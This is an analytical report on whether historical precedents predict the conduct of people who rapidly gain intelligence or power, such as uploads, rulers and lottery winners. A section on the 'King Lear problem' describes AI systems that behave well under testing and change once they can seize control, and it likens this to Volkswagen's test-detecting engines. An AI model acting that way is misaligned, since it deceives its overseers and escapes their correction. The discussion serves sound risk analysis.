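# Historical precedent for human behaviour after rapid gains in intelligence or power

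## The question and what would count as a precedent

Psychologists, historians and economists have studied what people do after quickly gaining wealth or high office, as when a cleaner wins the lottery or an election puts a provincial governor in command of an army. Some writers on the future of technology now use the same evidence to consider a harder question: how would a person or small group act if they quickly became far more intelligent or powerful than everyone else, and what in the past could tell us?

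Nobody has observed the kind of rapid gain this report considers, so we have to rely on precedents, meaning past cases similar enough in the relevant features to support a prediction. People who consider the question disagree about how the powerful behave, but they disagree at least as much about which features are relevant, and that choice determines how much of history counts as evidence.

### Who asks, and why

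The question entered AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, partly through discussion of uploads. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical computer emulation of a particular human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes how one upload might come to dominate everyone else. A successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It would also be much easier to enhance than a biological brain, since an engineer could run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its architecture. Past some point, the enhanced upload could work out further improvements to itself, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one former human would reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else remained roughly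 as intelligent as before. The upload could then perhaps use its lead to gain power by inventing new technologies.

Bostrom then imagines that the upload is egoistical and wants to stop anyone else from uploading. The whole future might come to reflect one person's preferences. He leaves open how likely an ordinary person would be to behave like that, and most of the danger in the scenario depends on it.

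Ten years later the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked an independent writer to summarise what academic psychologists had found about people in positions of power. He posted the result online in July 2012. He thought the findings relevant to the conduct of powerful uploads, and to future people in general, because the economist Robin Hanson had argued that continued growth would make differences in wealth and power ever more extreme. One reader suggested that the findings also bear on the game-theoretic argument that AIs will want to cooperate with us because cooperation pays. That argument looks much weaker if humans exploit each other more as their power over each other grows. The writer warned that the studies were generally small, took place in laboratories and universities, and involved slight shifts of power or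 mere reminders of it. Those conditions are very different from the position of a mind that can outthink the rest of the species.

Writers on human enhancement approach the question through biology. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) asks whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would raise or lower the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning the risk that AI with abilities as broad as ours causes human extinction or permanent ruin. He expects amplification to lower it and invites counterarguments. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that the methods will be open to everyone, because restricting them to morally good people seems infeasible and ethically fraught. On that assumption, a defender of amplification has to consider what ordinary people, and not only kind ones, would do with much better minds.

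A third group of writers worries about people whose own minds stay the same but who control very capable AI. Bostrom also considered this case, describing a small group that controls the first superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field) and selects its goals. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that some of the dynamics that could let a misaligned AI seize power could also let the humans in control of an AI do so, and it appeals to history, where unchecked power has led to tyranny and atrocities. Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, thinks that this appeal to history fails and that one person's control over an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would more likely than not turn out well. He also reports finding almost no other close analysis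 of the question, which seems accurate, since few of the many people with a firm intuition about it have argued for their view at length.

### The terms

Power is the capacity to get one's way. "Power over" is control of other people, such as a jailer has over prisoners. "Power to" is the ability to achieve things, such as curing a disease or crossing an ocean. People often have both, but they can have one without the other. An inventor working alone may have a good deal of "power to" and no "power over" anybody. A royal favourite may be able to ruin a rival but not know how to build a bridge.

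*HIA and X-risk part 2* uses a working definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck, rather than strength, stamina or money. This includes mathematics, engineering, judgement, political charisma, creativity and performance under stress, but not kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation, determination or conscientiousness. Excluding kindness is sensible, because including it would decide by definition whether more intelligent people behave better. But the definition includes wisdom and empathy, which many people would count as a large part of behaving well, so it still partly has this problem. This is mostly not a problem in practice, because tsvibt uses IQ as the working measure, reasoning that a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. He concedes that boosting only the measurable traits could be distorting.

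Intelligence is primarily power to do things. It becomes power over other people when someone can outthink those who want to stop him, which depends more on his lead over them than on his absolute level of intelligence. If everyone gained 40 IQ points on the same day, everyone could do more, but nobody would gain control over anyone else as a result. Open access to enhancement would therefore reduce the worry about domination, but only partly, because most adults already alive would get little of the benefit.

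A rapid gain is a large increase in the abilities or power of a person or group that happens too fast for their habits, or for other people, to adjust. This definition sets no fixed number of months. A family that grows rich over three generations would not count, because it has time to learn to handle its wealth and its neighbours have time to respond, for example by taxing it.

A check is any arrangement that lets others watch, refuse, punish or remove a holder of power. An audit is a check, and so is a soldier's ability to disobey an order. Secure power is power that its holder cannot lose to rivals, subjects or successors. The closest established concept is the "singleton", which Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* defines as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government. The difference matters for conduct, because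 a singleton might be a council whose members can vote each other out. The order would then be safe from rivals, but no individual in it would hold secure power.

### Five features of the case people want to predict

Ordinary good fortune differs from the cases above in how large the gain is, how fast it comes, how easily it can be lost, how much the holder still needs other people's cooperation, and whether the holder's mind changes.

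Writers on enhancement discuss intelligence gains of very different sizes. *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, between two and a little over three standard deviations, which would make an average person a genius or put a genius among the smartest people in the world. The goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to produce many people seven standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion is that intelligent, so with eight billion people alive, the odds are roughly a hundred to one against such a person existing now. Living geniuses may be a reasonable guide to how people at the lower level behave, but there is almost certainly nobody to study at the higher one.

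Geniuses have also been clever since childhood, so they are poor evidence of how people behave after a rapid gain. Embryo enhancement, the most discussed biological route, has the same limitation. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. By the definition above, this is hardly a rapid gain for the child, who would have been enhanced from birth, and parents, schools and governments would have two decades' notice.

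In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the AI safety writer Wei Dai gives the clearest argument for why the speed of a gain in power should affect how people behave. Machine-learning systems tend to go wrong under distributional shift, when circumstances differ from those in which they were trained and tested. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be exempt. Even an AI that did what its users wanted might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. The argument relies on an analogy between trained machines and people brought up in ordinary life, and it needs evidence from actual people before it can be given much weight. But it identifies a possible effect of speed that a study of people who gained power slowly would miss.

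Herd observes that no leader in history has had enough power to prevent his own death, and that most monarchs who lost power risked torture and death for themselves and their families. A ruler in that position has motives for both cruelty and restraint that a perfectly safe one would lack, so we can't tell from this alone whether perfect safety would make a ruler more or less cruel.

A ruler can be secure and still depend on other people. An elderly king in a quiet country may be in little danger of losing his throne, yet need ministers, soldiers and taxpayers for everything he does. Past rulers needed their subjects' labour and loyalty, and Herd thinks they treated their subjects according to that need. Large enterprises, including coups, have required thousands of people who could refuse, but someone with enough capable machines would need very few people.

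An upload differs from a person who commands an AI because the upload's own mind changes. The commander keeps the same brain, habits and attachments, so evidence from a past ruler's life might in principle apply to him. An upload that has rebuilt its own architecture several times may no longer think as the original person did, and whether the original's character and values would survive is an open question. Evidence about rulers is therefore much more directly relevant to the commander than to the upload. Discussions of "superhuman power" that don't distinguish the two cases tend to apply evidence from one to the other.

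Four familiar cases compare as follows. The ratings are rough, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Case | Size of gain | Speed | Security against loss | Independence from others | Change in the mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winner | Small: a richer private citizen | One day | Fair: the law protects the money, but the winner can squander it | Low: money works only while others will sell | None |
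| Newly elected president | Large, within the limits of an office | Months, usually after years of climbing | Low: a fixed term, voters, courts | Low: officials and soldiers carry out the orders | None |
| Conquering general | Large, over the conquered | Months to years | Low: mutiny, revolt, rivals, old age | Low: needs an army and local collaborators | None |
| Hypothetical upload | Possibly beyond every other mind | Possibly very fast | Possibly high, if no rival catches up | Possibly high, if machines do the work | Yes: speed, hardware and design |

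The lottery winner matches the target on speed and on little else. Lotteries are still very useful as evidence because chance picks the winners, and researchers have made use of this. Presidents and generals come closer on the size of the gain, but they competed for their positions, so it's hard to tell from their conduct in office whether power changed them or whether people like that tend to gain power. None of the three real cases scores above "low" for independence, and none involves rebuilding the mind.

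Only the upload has all five features, and nobody has ever observed one. Each "possibly" in its row rests on argument alone and could be wrong. An upload running on computers that someone else owns and can switch off would hold its position less securely than the lottery winner holds the money.

We could study the features separately, using lottery winners for speed and conquerors for size, and then combine the results only if each feature had the same effect on conduct regardless of the others. There is no particular reason to think so. Great power might push the same person in opposite directions depending on whether they were under constant threat or perfectly safe, and then no amount of evidence about threatened rulers would predict how a safe one would behave.

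### Four answers

The change account holds that having power alters how a person thinks and acts. If so, laboratory experiments that give people even a little power would be informative. The selection account holds that people already disposed to misuse power are more likely to win it. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that many of the mechanisms that concentrate power have bad selection effects. If the selection account is right, a long list of bad rulers is weak evidence about someone who gains power through luck. Herd argues that the competition for power is what has corrupted people, and that fully secure power would tend to make a basically decent person better. The last position is that past cases support no confident prediction in either direction, because they all lack the features most likely to matter.

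## Why so few past cases resemble a rapid gain in intelligence or power

The past is a decent guide to how the next president of a stable democracy will behave, because there have been many presidents and the job changes slowly. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt the precedents for rapid gains in intelligence or power, because of what the available cases lack and how we know about them.

### What is missing from the record

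Nobody has documented an adult whose general intelligence rose by a large amount in a short time. The nearest familiar case is childhood, when reasoning and knowledge grow enormously, but that growth is spread over many years and happens among adults who are stronger, know more and can say no. One critic of Herd's optimism imagined a three-year-old without those adults, who gets whatever he asks of an AI and meets no difficulty he hasn't requested. The critic thought the result would depend mostly on the child's whims. We therefore can't learn much from ordinary childhood about an adult who becomes more intelligent than everyone else within a month.

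Gains in power have a far longer record than gains in intelligence, but every ruler in that record needed other people and could lose his position, so his conduct usually has more than one explanation. A king who treated his peasants mildly may have cared about them or needed the harvest, and one who killed his cousins may have been cruel or expected them to kill him.

People draw opposite conclusions from the same kings. The Issawiki entry *Human safety problem* quotes a commenter who thinks human friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone gains much more power. On that view, a ruler who needed nobody would lose his main reason to be kind. Others think rulers mostly did terrible things to get something else, such as money or safety, so the main motive for cruelty would disappear once a ruler had both. Herd's claim that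 history does not apply to secure power relies partly on this second view.

The cases are also not fully independent, because rulers copy each other. Several communist governments adopted the one-party state and collective farming from the Soviet Union. Famines followed in more than one of those countries, but they are better evidence about collective farming than about what power does to people. The people who recorded past cases also had their own interests. Much of what we know about the early Roman emperors comes from Tacitus, a senator, and Suetonius, an imperial official, who both wrote under later dynasties. A new dynasty often benefits from making the old one look bad, while a living ruler can reward writers for praising him, so accounts can be too harsh or too favourable.

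Past cases are also confounded when a third factor affects both power and conduct. People often gain great power quickly during wars and revolutions, which kill people whoever is in charge. An ideology can both bring a man to power and give him reasons to kill. Leaders can also cause harm through ignorance, which makes it harder to infer their intentions from the results. In the Soviet "Ryazan miracle" of the late 1950s, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years afterwards. The damage is poor evidence that Khrushchev wanted anyone to go hungry.

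Suppose a historian wants to account for whether rulers were at war, whether they held a radical ideology and whether they were well informed. These three factors make eight combinations, so she needs at least sixteen rulers to compare a very powerful ruler with a weaker one in each. Even with sixteen, she couldn't tell whether a difference between the two rulers in a pair came from power or temperament.

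The sceptic can take this last argument too far. People bring less bad news to a ruler they fear, and a ruler whom nobody can stop may start the war himself. If power caused the ignorance or the war, the resulting deaths are partly a consequence of power, and a historian who adjusts for either removes some of the effect she set out to measure.

### What ten rulers could tell us

A short list of cases can establish little. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the historian finds ten rulers who gained great power quickly and judges that eight behaved badly. Her best estimate of the true rate of bad behaviour is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 44% to 97.5%. At a true rate of 44%, ten rulers would include eight or more bad ones only about 2.5% of the time. At 97.5%, they would include eight or fewer only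 about 2.5% of the time. Her result is therefore compatible with anything from slightly under half of such rulers behaving badly to nearly all of them doing so.

This assumes she classified everyone correctly. If hostile chroniclers slandered two of the eight, the true count is six out of ten, and the interval becomes 26% to 88%.

It also assumes that the ten cases are independent. Suppose instead that they fall into two groups of five, and that rulers within a group imitated each other or inherited the same institutions. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-group correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always behave identically. For *n* cases in groups of size *m*, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is

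*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.5, the effective sample size is 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 3.3. A sample that small is weak evidence of the true rate of bad behaviour. If two of three independent rulers behaved badly, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 9% to 99%, and even if all three did, it would still reach down to 29%.

Studying more rulers from the same two groups adds little evidence. Fifty rulers from each would make a hundred cases, but the formula counts them as only 3.9 independent cases, and with two groups and this correlation the figure can never exceed 4. Ten rulers from ten unrelated societies would provide more evidence than all hundred. This is a good reason to prefer evidence from different settings, even when each example is less dramatic than the life of a tyrant.

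These intervals don't include the uncertainty in extending the results from the rulers in the sample to someone in a position none of them held. The political scientists King and Zeng warned in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) that when a what-if question lies too far from the data, the answer comes from speculation and convenient assumptions, even if the statistical work is otherwise sound. Standard methods assume the chosen model is true, so they don't show how much the answer depends on it and can give a narrow interval for an estimate that is mostly guesswork.

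If misconduct rose steadily across every level of power that anyone has held, a straight line would fit the data well, but so would a curve that flattens just beyond the last observation, or one that turns downwards once the ruler is safe. All three would give similar predictions for past rulers, but far outside the data their predictions would range from near-certain misconduct to hardly any. More data on rulers from the old range would do little to help us choose between them. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, also by King and Zeng, proves that inferences depend more on the model the farther they are from the data, and provides tests for how serious the dependence is. An upload with secure power would lie beyond past rulers on several of the five features at once, so it's hard to see how a prediction about one could pass those tests.

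### Whether human values would carry over

The person who gains power may have a problem similar to the one with the historian's model, if Dai is right that human values are vulnerable to distributional shift. Issawiki calls such problems human safety problems, meaning human counterparts of known problems with AI.

Dai once thought that people probably have the equivalent of software bugs that make them behave badly in rare cases. Comparing people with machine learning systems made him more pessimistic. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, poorly marked subset of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

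Great power could take someone out of that region in several ways. His values might not apply to the new situation, so they would give more or less random answers. New technology might offer him pleasures that part of him can't resist, as video games already do for some people. Even an honest attempt to find out what he wants most could go wrong. Attackers can fool an image classifier by searching for adversarial examples, inputs that exploit its flaws. A powerful AI searching for whatever its owner likes best might in effect be running the same search on him. It might also give him an extremely persuasive but mistaken moral argument. All of this could happen without the AI or its owner meaning any harm, so it differs from the familiar idea that power corrupts.

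Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among our built-in safety mechanisms. One reader disagreed and saw instincts as the safeguard and reflection as the danger. Someone might conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. In that case, we should hope he follows his instincts.

Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a game on a very powerful computer that accidentally evolves creatures who seem to be sentient. Most people's instincts aren't a reliable guide to whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first makes that all right even if he never plans to resume it, or whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies elsewhere. Leaving the game running forever isn't clearly the safe choice, since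 the computer might do more good if used for something else.

Dai later suggested treating instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. He noted that this fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or if one is confident enough to override the other. The reader's safeguard is also weaker in people with great power, because revulsion at killing is probably strongest in someone who has to do it himself, and rulers have usually had others do it for them.

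Another researcher thought the analogy weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice that a situation is strange. Human reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those in which it evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers are often very close to the images they were trained on. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given time and friendly people to talk to, but he thought this might happen only for the few who are especially good at it. He pointed to Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where people had already exploited flaws in others' judgement. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers the critic some support, noting that image models have weaknesses humans lack but can still be reliable enough for real-world use, even outside their training distribution.

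A third reader asked how someone's values could be wrong at all, since they are presumably the standard by which we judge his choices. Dai answered that if a person's preferences become random in some strange situation, it doesn't seem right to treat them as his real values. He admitted that he didn't know how to make this precise. His answer does fit a common view of addiction, that what an addict wants most urgently is not what he really values.

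The analogy shows that values could fail after a rapid gain, but not how often they would. Modern life is some evidence that values can survive a large change of surroundings, since most people in cities get along with thousands of strangers, which our distant ancestors never had to do. But that change took many generations, and laws and customs developed along the way, so it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a change of similar size took a year.

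### The King Lear problem

Even if human values were perfectly robust, it would still be hard to know how someone would behave once they had power over you if you had only seen them without it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* with the example of King Lear. At the start of Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom among his daughters according to how well they profess to love him. Two of them flatter him until they have the land and then show their contempt.

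Karnofsky points out that developers can modify or shut down an AI system while they are testing it, but later there may be many such systems with a real chance to take control. Good behaviour during testing may not carry over to that situation. He calls this arguably the most inconvenient distributional shift possible, since a system might change its behaviour precisely because it can now win.

Karnofsky compares this problem with the Volkswagen scandal. The company programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and by working out how the device operated. Neither method transfers easily to an AI that might seize control of the world. The equivalent of a road test would be to give the AI a real chance to seize control,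 which nobody should do. Working out how the AI operates may also fail, because people may not understand the inside of the system well enough.

We know a fair amount about human motives, and most of us have watched acquaintances gain a little power. But it is hard to test how someone would behave with secure power. Examiners must be able to end a trial, which means the candidate's power isn't secure, and a clever candidate will know that.

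Two kinds of evidence partly get round this problem. A ruler's conduct depends largely on whether he believes he is safe, so a ruler who wrongly thought himself untouchable is better evidence than one who was safer but lived in fear. A ruler's letters and precautions might show how safe he felt. We can also look at how someone treats those who can't retaliate, such as young children, prisoners or animals. This is informative because the person has little to gain by pretending, provided nobody whose opinion he cares about is watching. However, having one prisoner at one's mercy is still very different from having everyone at one's mercy.

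### How to use an imperfect precedent

A past case can be informative even if it differs from a rapid gain in intelligence or power. Much of medicine relies on imperfect comparisons of this kind. Karnofsky mentions that researchers test drugs in laboratory dishes, then in animals and then in people, and that results at each stage predict the next reasonably well despite the differences between animals and people. Partial analogies can be useful in the same way if we don't expect exact forecasts from them, but they have to meet some conditions.

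The least demanding use of past cases is to learn the direction of an effect, such as whether more power tends to make people more or less considerate. This requires comparing people who differ in power but in little else, which is why random or nearly random gains are so valuable. It also requires results that agree across settings that didn't influence each other. If power made no difference, six independent studies would all find effects in the same direction by chance only one time in 32. Applying the result to people whose power is secure then requires a reason to think that security would not reverse the effect.

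A dose-response pattern, where conduct changes steadily as power increases, would be stronger evidence. It needs at least three levels of power, and preferably many more, because two can't show whether the change is steady. Researchers would have to measure conduct the same way at each level and keep the holder's security and need for other people roughly constant. Otherwise they might mistake the effects of fearing the loss of power for the effects of having more of it. It would also help to measure how conduct changes with security. If rulers reliably became kinder as their hold on power became more secure, that would be much more relevant to the case of interest than any number of tyrants who feared losing power. Even then, the trend might stop or reverse at levels of security beyond any on record.

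In principle, mechanisms can be applied to cases furthest from those already observed. If rulers become cruel mainly because they fear being overthrown, someone with nothing to fear should be less cruel, but if the main cause is that nobody contradicts them, someone who needs nobody's help should be worse. To use either mechanism, we would need evidence for each of its steps and for its starting conditions still holding in the new case. We would also need some assurance that no other effect, too small to notice before, would become dominant at the new scale. Engineers encountered such an effect in 1940, when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate gale. They understood how to make a bridge carry weight, but this one was so slender and flexible that the wind could set it twisting, which had hardly mattered in stiffer designs.

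Researchers could also test the predictions on smaller gains in power. If laboratory findings about students with a little power fail to predict how mayors behave, nobody should use them to predict how an emperor would behave. If they do predict how mayors behave, and findings about mayors predict how national leaders behave, then there is some evidence for extending the predictions to people with even more power, though this last step would remain uncertain because researchers could not check it.

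How much this matters depends on the kind of rapid gain. Past rulers are mainly evidence about a person who commands an AI, and such a person would probably not be secure at first. Like a new dictator, he might still need engineers and guards for a while, and have rivals who could stop him. Past cases should be a better guide to his behaviour in those first weeks than to his behaviour a century later, though what he did in those weeks might determine who could still oppose him later.

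## Two accounts of misconduct by the powerful: power changes people, or the wrong people win it

The change and selection accounts are different explanations for why many rulers have behaved badly. People usually quote Lord Acton in support of the change account, although he seems to have believed both.

### What Acton claimed

In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of April 1887, Acton and Mandell Creighton disagreed about how historians should judge past popes. Acton was a Catholic historian and Liberal peer, and Creighton was an Anglican clergyman writing a history of the papacy. Acton complained that Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, even though the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had created a special tribunal for persecution, with its own officials, laws and cruel procedures. He also rejected what he took to be Creighton's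 general rule, that historians should presume popes and kings innocent.

Acton thought the presumption should be against rulers and grow stronger with their power, since the law seldom reaches a king and historians have to make up for that. His reason was the famous claim that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." In the next sentence, he added that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse. His claim that they are usually bad even without authority is close to the selection account.

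Acton's evidence was a handful of examples. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan, and he would have hanged them both. But great crimes usually take power to commit, so the people who commit them will mostly be powerful, whether or not power made them worse. Acton was arguing about where the burden of proof should lie, and his examples support that argument better than they support a law of psychology.

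In his reply, Creighton agreed that men in power have almost always had lower morals than the mass of people, but he called them "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power" and concluded that we should pity them. His own explanation was that a pope or a minister acts for an institution, and will do wrong on its behalf with a quieter conscience than he would for himself. He added that the forces behind such a man also limit how badly he can behave with impunity. If Creighton was right, someone whose power rested on no institution would have neither the excuse nor the limit.

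Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, noticed that Acton's sentence about power corrupting could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him, because if power would corrupt anybody, a corrupt king is partly a victim of his position.

### How power might change a person

Acton did not explain how power corrupts. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the most influential explanation, the approach-inhibition theory of power. It assumes that people have one psychological system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. People with power have more rewards within reach and less reason to fear punishment, so their reward-seeking system becomes more active. They feel better, pay more attention to what they want, rely more on quick habits of thought and act more on impulse. People without power have more to fear, so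 they watch others closely, think carefully and hold back.

On this theory, a powerful person can behave badly without any new wish to hurt anyone, because power makes him quicker to notice what he wants and slower to notice other people's objections. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the 2003 paper, lists among the theory's predictions that powerful people stereotype more, judge others' attitudes less accurately and interrupt more. One piece of evidence is that United States Supreme Court justices writing for a minority reasoned with more complexity than those writing for a unanimous court. That fits the theory, but a justice in the minority, unlike one writing for a unanimous court, also has an opposing argument to answer, which may explain the difference.

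Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 1,712 results from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants in all, and found the theory well supported. Power was more strongly associated with the pursuit of rewards than with reduced caution, and it affected behaviour mostly through emotion.

However, much of this behaviour is not corrupt. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey says that powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, make risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. He compares power to caffeine, which strengthens what would normally be there. His results are therefore good evidence that power makes people less inhibited, but much weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

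They also leave open whether behaviour changes because people hold power or because they feel powerful. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results from 154 papers and treated the two separately. People with objective power, such as chief executives, tended to feel more powerful and therefore acted more boldly, but holding the position also directly made them more inhibited. Feelings of power explained behaviour better than position did. A dictator who feels powerless might therefore be more cautious than a head of department who feels powerful, at least in the respects these studies measured.

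Tests have also failed to support some plausible steps in the mechanism, such as the idea that people who feel powerful care less about their reputation. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies of this idea, whose plans the researchers fixed in advance. In two of them, the usual methods for making participants feel more powerful did not work. In the third, a modified method did, but the researchers found no evidence that the participants cared less about their reputation.

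A ruler could also get worse because the people around him start to behave differently. Anyone whose job or safety depends on him has a reason to praise his plans and hide bad news, as the Soviet official in the Ryazan affair did. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that this can happen even when the leader isn't vain. If a manager has to judge a subordinate's work partly by comparing it with her own opinion, the subordinate gains by guessing that opinion and repeating it.

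A calculation with invented figures shows how badly this can mislead a ruler. Suppose half of his plans are bad, and an honest adviser objects to a bad plan 80% of the time and never objects to a good one. If ten honest advisers reach their views independently and all approve, the chance that the plan is bad is about one in ten million. Now suppose the advisers are afraid, and each objects to a bad plan only 10% of the time. Unanimous approval then leaves a 26% chance that the plan is bad, but a ruler who doesn't realise his advisers are afraid will feel certain that it is good.

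Advisers willing to contradict a leader can reduce this problem. In an interview with The Conversation, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, calls such people "toe-holders", a term he credits to Franklin Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe. Howe died in April 1936, and less than a year later Roosevelt announced his plan to add up to six judges to the Supreme Court, one of the worst political mistakes of his presidency. Howe's absence may not explain the mistake, because Roosevelt had also just won 46 of the 48 states, which might have made him overconfident whoever was advising him.

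In *Hubris syndrome*, Owen (2008) thinks that power can give leaders something close to an illness. He describes a condition that becomes more likely the longer leaders hold power and the more of it they have, and that usually fades when they lose it. He names four heads of government from the previous hundred years who he thinks developed it: David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair. He considers it less likely in people who stay modest and open to criticism and have a sense of humour.

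Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson formally proposed this in the journal *Brain* in 2009. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, excessive concern with image, a messianic way of talking, use of the royal "we", and a belief that history or God will vindicate the leader. Owen writes in HuffPost that seven of the 14 are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder and two more correspond to other personality disorders, which leaves five distinctive ones. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five.

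That definition is loose. Any of 280 different sets of three symptoms would qualify, and two leaders could both have the syndrome without sharing a symptom. Owen and Davidson also worked from the public record and biographies, and Owen had been a rival of Thatcher's as leader of a small opposition party. A historian with different politics might well have picked four other leaders.

Using the syndrome as evidence for the change account is also somewhat circular. Owen told The Psychologist that it occurs only in people without mental illness who previously had "normal" personalities. This excludes leaders who always behaved this way, so every remaining case is one of change by definition. A better test would be what share of leaders with normal personalities develop the symptoms. About three dozen people served as president or prime minister in the two countries over that century. If Owen's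 list of four is complete, roughly one in nine developed the syndrome, which suggests that high office alone is not enough to cause it.

The fading of symptoms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a retired prime minister has fewer occasions to say "we" on behalf of the nation. It also doesn't clearly distinguish hubris from a lasting personality disorder. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2011), Owen says he doesn't know exactly how the syndrome relates to narcissistic personality disorder, and notes that only about half of people diagnosed with that disorder still have it at follow-up.

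Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, is more confident. He thinks substantial evidence shows that the syndrome can develop after someone has held great power for a long time. He proposes that psychiatrists classify it as a personality change rather than a personality disorder, since personality disorders begin by early adulthood. His proposal would at least make researchers look at what a leader was like before gaining power. But long-serving leaders are also unusual people, and if supreme self-confidence helps leaders stay in office, those who serve longer will be more hubristic even if nobody changes.

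### Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument

The mechanisms above don't explain why power over others feels good, or why reformers so often come to resemble the rulers they replaced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, has an evolutionary explanation for both.

He begins with an ancestor who gains power in his tribe. If this man takes several wives and gives his children more of the meat, he will leave more descendants than someone who gains power and shares everything. But he can't win support by announcing this plan, and lying about it is risky, because people are imperfect liars and others may notice. Natural selection would therefore favour a man who sincerely believes that the current leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for the good of everyone. Once he has power, he finds that he enjoys it, and he comes to believe that a few extra wives are a fair reward for his work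 and that his own children deserve more.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution selects for this behaviour without anyone having to intend it. The young revolutionary has no secret plan to behave this way and does not know how he will respond to power, so we can infer almost nothing from his sincerity about how he will rule. Yudkowsky concludes that we shouldn't think of people who succumb to power as a separate and nastier type of human being. He reports a mild case of his own. After a journalist treated him unfairly, he realised that he could publish a one-sided account of the journalist and get away with it. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure, which he had to fight down for several minutes.

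Yudkowsky recognises that the story fits badly with anthropologists' belief that hunter-gatherer bands were mostly egalitarian. He also thinks that people can resist the temptation, as George Washington did, though he would not trust someone with absolute power just because they had resisted it before.

Several readers objected. One thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how alike people are. Evolution can maintain several types of person in a population at once, for example when a type does well only while it is rare. Different institutions then promote different types, so the people who succeed in Silicon Valley are unlike those who win democratic elections or rise within the Chinese Communist Party. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it leaves room for the selection account even within an evolutionary explanation.

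Another reader distinguished wanting "power to" from wanting "power over". Anyone with a goal has an obvious reason to want the means to achieve it, so only the enjoyment of dominating others needs a separate evolutionary explanation. Even that enjoyment would have evolved in small groups and might not extend to ruling millions. The same reader suggested that petty officials are a better test than tyrants of whether power changes people, because they have not fought nearly as hard for their positions. Many of them do act capriciously, but that could come from boredom, laziness or a habit of testing what they can get away with.

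Phil Goetz made the most basic objection. He wanted Yudkowsky to define "corrupt" and then check whether people in power are more corrupt than people without it. The evolutionary story explains why a challenger would believe that the current leaders are corrupt, whether or not they are. Without that check, Yudkowsky may have explained something that doesn't happen, or that happens much less often than challengers claim.

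### Who seeks power, and who wins it

In *How Power Corrupts*, McKay interviewed the political scientist Brian Klaas, who has spent years talking to former dictators, war criminals and other people who abused power. Klaas thinks that power does corrupt, but that we pay too little attention to the people who never seek it. Students who try out for a school basketball team are taller than average. Similarly, he says, people high in the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy are more likely to want power and are good at getting it.

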